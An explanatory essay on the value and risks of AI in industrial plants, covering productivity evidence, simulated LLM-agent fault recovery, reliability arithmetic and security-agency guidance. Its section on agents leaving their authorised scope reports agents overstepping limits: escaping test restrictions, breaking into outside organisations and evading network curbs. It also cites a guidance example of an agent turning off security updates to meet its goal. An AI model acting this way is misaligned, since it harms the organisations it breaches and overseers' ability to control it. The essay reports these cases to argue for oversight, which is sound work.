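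Official statistics do not establish which kinds of AI have produced industrial value. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, compares how widely each sector had adopted AI in 2025 with the sector's contribution to productivity growth. The results were mixed. Whole sectors are also too broad to separate one kind of AI from another, because a manufacturer that uses a chatbot for its emails and one that uses a neural network to run its furnace both count as adopters.

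### What the published figures leave out

Suppliers have little reason to publish failures, which can make published savings look much larger than those typically achieved. Suppose 20 companies each test a controller that saves nothing, and differences in weather and raw materials typically throw their measurements off by 4 percentage points in either direction. The luckiest company would, on average, appear to save about 7.5%. If the other 19 published nothing, readers would see only that apparent success.

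Such an accident is less likely in the building trials, because the developers reported both sites and explained how they had compared the controllers. The ENEOS program has run too long for lucky weather alone to explain its results. But buyers still can't tell from this how many similar projects companies quietly abandoned. McKinsey's survey avoids this problem because it covers failures as well as successes, but it relies on respondents' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

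Mature automation biases the record in the other direction, because people no longer report its benefits as gains from AI. Rathwell, writing for PERA, describes optimisers that refineries used in the mid-1970s to choose gasoline blends. The relationships were too complicated for experienced blenders to recognise a bad answer, so staff tested each proposed blend in a laboratory and a test engine before making it in bulk. In the 1990s, plants ran expert systems built from the rules of their best operators. Rathwell regards current AI as the latest stage of 50 years of such work.

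Little of that work would appear in today's figures. The Census Bureau defined AI as a system that can "perceive and learn about its environment" and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A PID loop, a fixed optimiser and a programmed robot don't learn, so a plant that depended on all three could correctly report using no AI. XCON's savings would be missing for the same reason. Even perfectly accurate survey answers would therefore understate what narrow systems already contribute to the total, though not what they could still add.

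### How to measure the narrow share

Each of these studies measures the return on one system, how many companies use AI, or the effect of all AI together. None measures what share of industrial value comes from narrow systems, so the 3, 2 and 4 units in the invented plant are assumptions that no one can yet replace with measurements.

A direct study would randomly assign plants to add narrow systems, general-purpose systems, both or neither. The researchers would classify each system by what its users can ask it to do, and would subtract the cost of installing, checking and maintaining it from any gains. They would need to follow the plants for at least five years to get past any early dip.

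They would need the group with both because the two kinds of system may help or hinder each other. The gains might look like this:

| | Without a general system | With a general system |
|---|---|---|
| Without new narrow systems | 0 | 4 |
| With new narrow systems | 5 | 12 |

Here the narrow systems add 5 units of value alone, but 8 in a plant that already has a general system, perhaps because the general system helps engineers tune and repair them. Their share of the 12 units could range from 42% to 67%, depending on how much credit they get for the 3 units that require both kinds of system. Even a perfect experiment would therefore not settle whether narrow systems produced most of the value.

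By a common rule of thumb, the study would need about 400 plants in each of its four groups, or 1,600 in total, to detect a 2% gain if plants' results vary by about 10% for unrelated reasons. The Census Bureau already surveys many more plants than that, but it can't tell companies what to install. A company with dozens of similar plants could run a smaller version by randomly choosing which plants get each system first, and could reduce the number it needs by comparing each plant with its own earlier results. In the meantime, the Bureau could learn a good deal by including separate survey questions about fixed automation, narrow learned systems and general-purpose models.

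## How general-purpose agents perform in and around industrial plants

What a general-purpose agent is worth to a plant, and how much harm it can do there, both depend on its authority. Suppose a reactor is running too warm. An agent could have any of four degrees of involvement:

| Degree | What the agent does | How a mistake could reach the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Explains what the manual says about high temperatures | An operator acts on a wrong explanation |
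| Proposing setpoints | Suggests cutting the feed by 10% | An operator enters a bad value |
| Changing setpoints with approval | Prepares the cut and makes it once an operator agrees | An operator approves a bad change |
| Acting alone | Cuts the feed and reports it afterwards | Directly, unless a separate limit or safety function stops it |

The third degree is safer than the fourth only if the operator checks each change before approving it. Someone who has approved 200 sensible changes may approve the next one without looking. CISA and its partners warn that staff can come to rely too much on AI, and suggest training them to test its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor. Reading the agent's explanation is a weaker check, because the explanation may repeat the mistake.

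The learned controller at ENEOS moved from the second degree to the fourth in a real plant, but it was a narrow system. It is unclear whether any plant has given a language-model agent as much authority. CISA's guidance names no deployments. In a McKinsey survey, 3% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in manufacturing, but they could be using them for anything from paperwork to control.

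### Recovering from simulated faults

Researchers have tested language-model agents on faults, where conventional automation is weakest. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) notes that plants still depend heavily on operators when a fault occurs that the control program's designers did not plan for. The operators have to interpret the alarms and find a safe way to keep the plant running.

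In the experiments reported by Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, agents did this in simulation, without human approval:

1. Ordinary monitoring software detects a fault and tells the agents what it is.
2. A language model reads an extract from a database of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits, and chooses a state to aim for.
3. A second language-model agent chooses which pumps and valves to switch on, or which setpoints to change.
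4. A simulation tries out these actions with the fault present.
5. Fixed rules compare the result with the plant's limits. If it breaks one, the agents get the reason and try again.
6. If the agents don't find an acceptable plan in time, a conventional fallback takes over.

One simulated plant had four tanks that filled and emptied in sequence. The other was a reactor with three PID loops, and the agent could change their setpoints. The team tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-4.1-mini, ten times each on every fault.

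| Fault | GPT-4o-mini, successes in 10 | GPT-4.1-mini, successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weakened pump | 5 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 6 | 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surfaces | 9 | 8 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 4 | 10 |
| Total out of 80 | 64 | 78 |

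The agents typically took 30 to 60 seconds per run, which is fast enough for many supervisory decisions, but Vyas and colleagues rule out the method for safety systems that must respond in milliseconds. Some of the responses were sensible compromises, such as reducing the reactor's feed when the cooling surfaces fouled, which lowered both the heat and the output.

These results are promising, but the agents didn't have to find the fault, which is often the hardest part of a maintenance engineer's job. The simulation could check a plan only for faults that someone had already modelled, so it would miss unforeseen events. The framework also assumes that the simulation matches the plant.

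Vyas and colleagues did not compare the agents with human operators or a conventional recovery program. A search program could probably have solved the tank problem, which was to find a permitted route through a short list of known states. Vyas and colleagues do not intend the language model to replace such programs. They expect it to help more when a plan has to balance several setpoints, or when the information about a fault is in ordinary language.

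Other studies leave the same question open. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, report that agents dealt with a clogged pipe in a simulated mixing plant after a few corrections. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) includes a comparison with PID controllers, but it is a self-described preliminary investigation and claims only that agents with checks can do this kind of control. According to Vyas and colleagues, a 2023 building-control study by Song and others found that a language model did about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A building owner would need another reason to prefer the language model, such as a lower set-up cost.

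### What an average success rate hides

GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 80% of all runs but in only 40% of those with the stuck cooling valve. A plant that bought it based on the average could find that it usually failed to handle the fault most likely to overheat the reactor.

Ten runs per fault are also too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in 18. Even GPT-4.1-mini's 50 successes out of 50 on the tanks don't rule out a failure rate of about 6%.

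An average also counts every mistake equally. Suppose agent A makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, and each mistake wastes $2,000 of product. Agent B makes one mistake per 1,000 decisions, but one in ten of its mistakes wrecks a $5 million compressor. A is right 99% of the time and B 99.9%, yet A costs the plant $20,000 per 1,000 decisions and B an average of $500,000. Xu recommends reporting safety violations, cost and robustness as well as success, and requiring more checks for actions that can't be undone.

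### Longer tasks and a thousand decisions

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put this horizon at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that.

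No plant would accept an agent that failed half its tasks. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model has to succeed more often. A simple calculation gives an idea of how quickly the horizon shrinks. Suppose the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and the model is equally likely to fail at any point in its work:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
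| 80% | about 5 hours |
| 99% | about 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 80 seconds |

Only the first row is based on METR's measurements. A real model's failures won't follow this pattern exactly, and METR's tasks mostly involve software, not plants. But an agent that can sometimes do two days' work may still be unfit to run a pump unsupervised for 15 minutes.

Small error rates also add up. Suppose an agent makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that it makes 1,000 decisions without an error is

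0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. An agent that made a decision every ten minutes would reach 1,000 in a week. To have a 99% chance of an error-free week, it would have to be right about 99.999% of the time.

Real errors aren't independent, because the same misunderstanding can affect many decisions. For example, four of GPT-4o-mini's runs with the stuck cooling valve succeeded at the first attempt, and none of the others succeeded after the model was told what was wrong. If each new attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, four more attempts would have succeeded in about 87% of those remaining runs.

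When errors cluster, the 37% figure can make weeks with errors seem more common and less serious than they are. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine weeks out of ten, then makes ten in the other week because it has misread a new label. It is still right 99.9% of the time, and its chance of an error-free week is now 90%. But because the ten errors come together, they may affect both a pump and its spare. If 20 plants use the same model and receive the same labels, these errors could occur at all of them in the same week.

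An independent safety function makes an agent's errors less likely to cause an accident. The agent in the earlier example makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets one wrong on average. If one error in 100 would make a tank overflow, the tank would overflow about once every two years without a safety function. With the earlier safety function, which fails 1 time in 200, it would overflow about once in 385 years. That is still about five times as often as the once in 2,000 years calculated earlier for an ordinary controller. The safety function also does nothing about the other 51 errors a year, which may waste product or damage equipment. And the calculation assumes that the agent can't change the safety function or the sensor it uses.

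### Agents that left their authorised scope

In 2026, several agents broke out of limits set by their own developers. They were in training or in tests, mostly of their ability to find security weaknesses, and none was controlling a plant.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing and had meant to keep off the internet got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

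Both developers responded by stopping some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI had to pause training again in September after an agent in training got past a network restriction. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company also paused other work in which its most capable models use tools.

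Such incidents seem to be rare. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by a security company, says one laboratory disclosed six in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a plant that gave an agent 50 tasks a day would have an incident about every 15 months. A plant's rate could be much lower, because most plant work gives an agent no reason to attack anything, or higher, because a plant may watch its agents less closely than a laboratory does.

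The Hugging Face case is more useful as evidence of how agents fail together. If the agents had misbehaved independently, each with a 1-in-23,500 chance, 700 out of 1,200 would practically never have done so at once. The same article says that OpenAI's researchers blamed training that had rewarded the behaviour, and the agents could also communicate with one another. The risk of such shared failures is another reason not to rely on one copy of a model to check another.

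In October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI control incidents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. One of their examples is an agent that manipulates physical actuators without authorisation. They advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their restrictions, and to have ways of stopping the agents quickly.

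The definition leaves out actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, since someone did instruct those. This makes sense for a laboratory testing whether its model misbehaves by itself. Plant operators should count both kinds of action, because a valve that opens at the wrong time does the same damage whatever the cause.

### What the security agencies advise

Besides addressing whether a language model should make safety decisions, the December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners recommends that operators first consider whether an established technology would do the job. If they use AI, it recommends sending data out of the plant's network to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need permanent access to that network. An agent that only receives data can't open a valve, though it can still give bad advice.

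Under the guidance, plants that let AI influence control should include points at which a person can intervene, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Plants should also set limits beyond which control returns to ordinary automation or to people, and log the AI's actions under a separate identity. Investigators could then tell whether an operator or an agent had changed a setpoint.

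Six agencies from five countries went further in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers agents in any organisation. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. Following this advice would rule out the fourth degree of involvement for most important equipment, and probably much of the third.

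One of their reasons is that an agent may achieve its stated goal in a way its owner didn't want. In their example, an agent told to keep a computer system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to minimise a plant's downtime might similarly keep postponing inspections that require a shutdown. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* explains that organisations can later give agents more autonomy as their security controls mature, while people keep oversight of irreversible actions.

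Later guidance focuses on security and does not change this advice. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency urged owners of defence-related plant networks to assume that an intruder may already be inside and to keep verifying every user, device and message, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. Commands from an agent would need the same verification.

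CISA also wants essential services to be able to run for weeks or months while cut off from outside networks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports. That advice is about cyberattacks, but it also affects agents, because a plant that disconnected would immediately lose access to any language model running in a supplier's data centre.

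Plants also can't count on their staff to take over. The blog The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The blog got the figure through an industry coalition that campaigns for better plant security, so it may not represent all plants. Still, a plant that adds an agent would be wise to keep its conventional controllers working as well as its manual procedures.

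### People and fixed programs also fail

Supporters of agents can fairly reply that the alternatives are imperfect too. Operators get tired, differ in experience from shift to shift, and can miss the important alarm when hundreds sound at once. Fixed programs can also be dangerous, as MCAS was. It would be unreasonable to reject an agent for making some mistakes if the person or program it replaces makes more.

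A fair comparison tests the agent and whoever does the job now on the same events. Averages can mislead here too. Suppose operators mishandle 8 out of 100 upsets and an agent would mishandle 5. The agent looks better, but if those 5 include a gas release that the operators always prevent, the plant would be less safe with the agent. The plant could let the agent handle the kinds of upset it handles better and leave the gas release to the operators.

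Agents are also improving quickly. In the fault tests, the newer model succeeded in all ten runs with the stuck cooling valve, while the older one succeeded in four. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that METR's 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the 14 minutes in the calculation above would grow to an eight-hour shift in about 21 months. This assumes that the trend continues, that it applies equally to very high success rates, and that skill with software carries over to plants. Nobody has shown that all three are true, but a company shouldn't base a ten-year plan on what agents can do today.

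Rapid improvement also makes it harder to build a safety record. The ENEOS controller ran for more than four years, whereas suppliers may replace a language model within months. The new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well.

### The record that would justify more authority

A plant could build a record of an agent's performance by letting it propose actions without carrying them out. For each proposal, staff would note what the operator did instead, what happened to the plant, and whether the proposal would have broken a limit. They should also log every action that a permission check blocked, since an agent that keeps trying to exceed its limits is a risk even if it never succeeds.

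To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 proposals are harmful, the plant would need about 3,000 harmless proposals in a row. At 20 a day, that takes 150 days. If the supplier replaced the model every four months, the plant would never reach 3,000 with any one version. It would need a contract that kept the same version available, or a set of tests it could repeat quickly on each new version.

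3,000 good proposals would prove little if they all came from a spring when the plant ran smoothly. The count is valid only if the trials are independent, and 50 proposals during one upset are closer to a single trial. Rare faults would also be missing. If a cooling valve sticks twice a year, collecting 3,000 cases would take 1,500 years. The plant could instead simulate 3,000 cases in about 50 hours, at a minute each, and then try a few on real equipment during a planned shutdown. The tests should include faults that the agent's developers haven't seen, such as two small failures at once.

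The plant could then extend the agent's authority one type of action at a time. It might first let the agent change a setpoint by up to 2% without approval, where the process responds slowly and an operator can easily reverse the change. The existing controller or the operators would do the same job on alternate days, as in the trials in commercial buildings. Even if the agent handled setpoints well, that alone would not qualify it to start a compressor. If someone replaced the model or altered the equipment, the agent would lose its authority until it passed the tests again.
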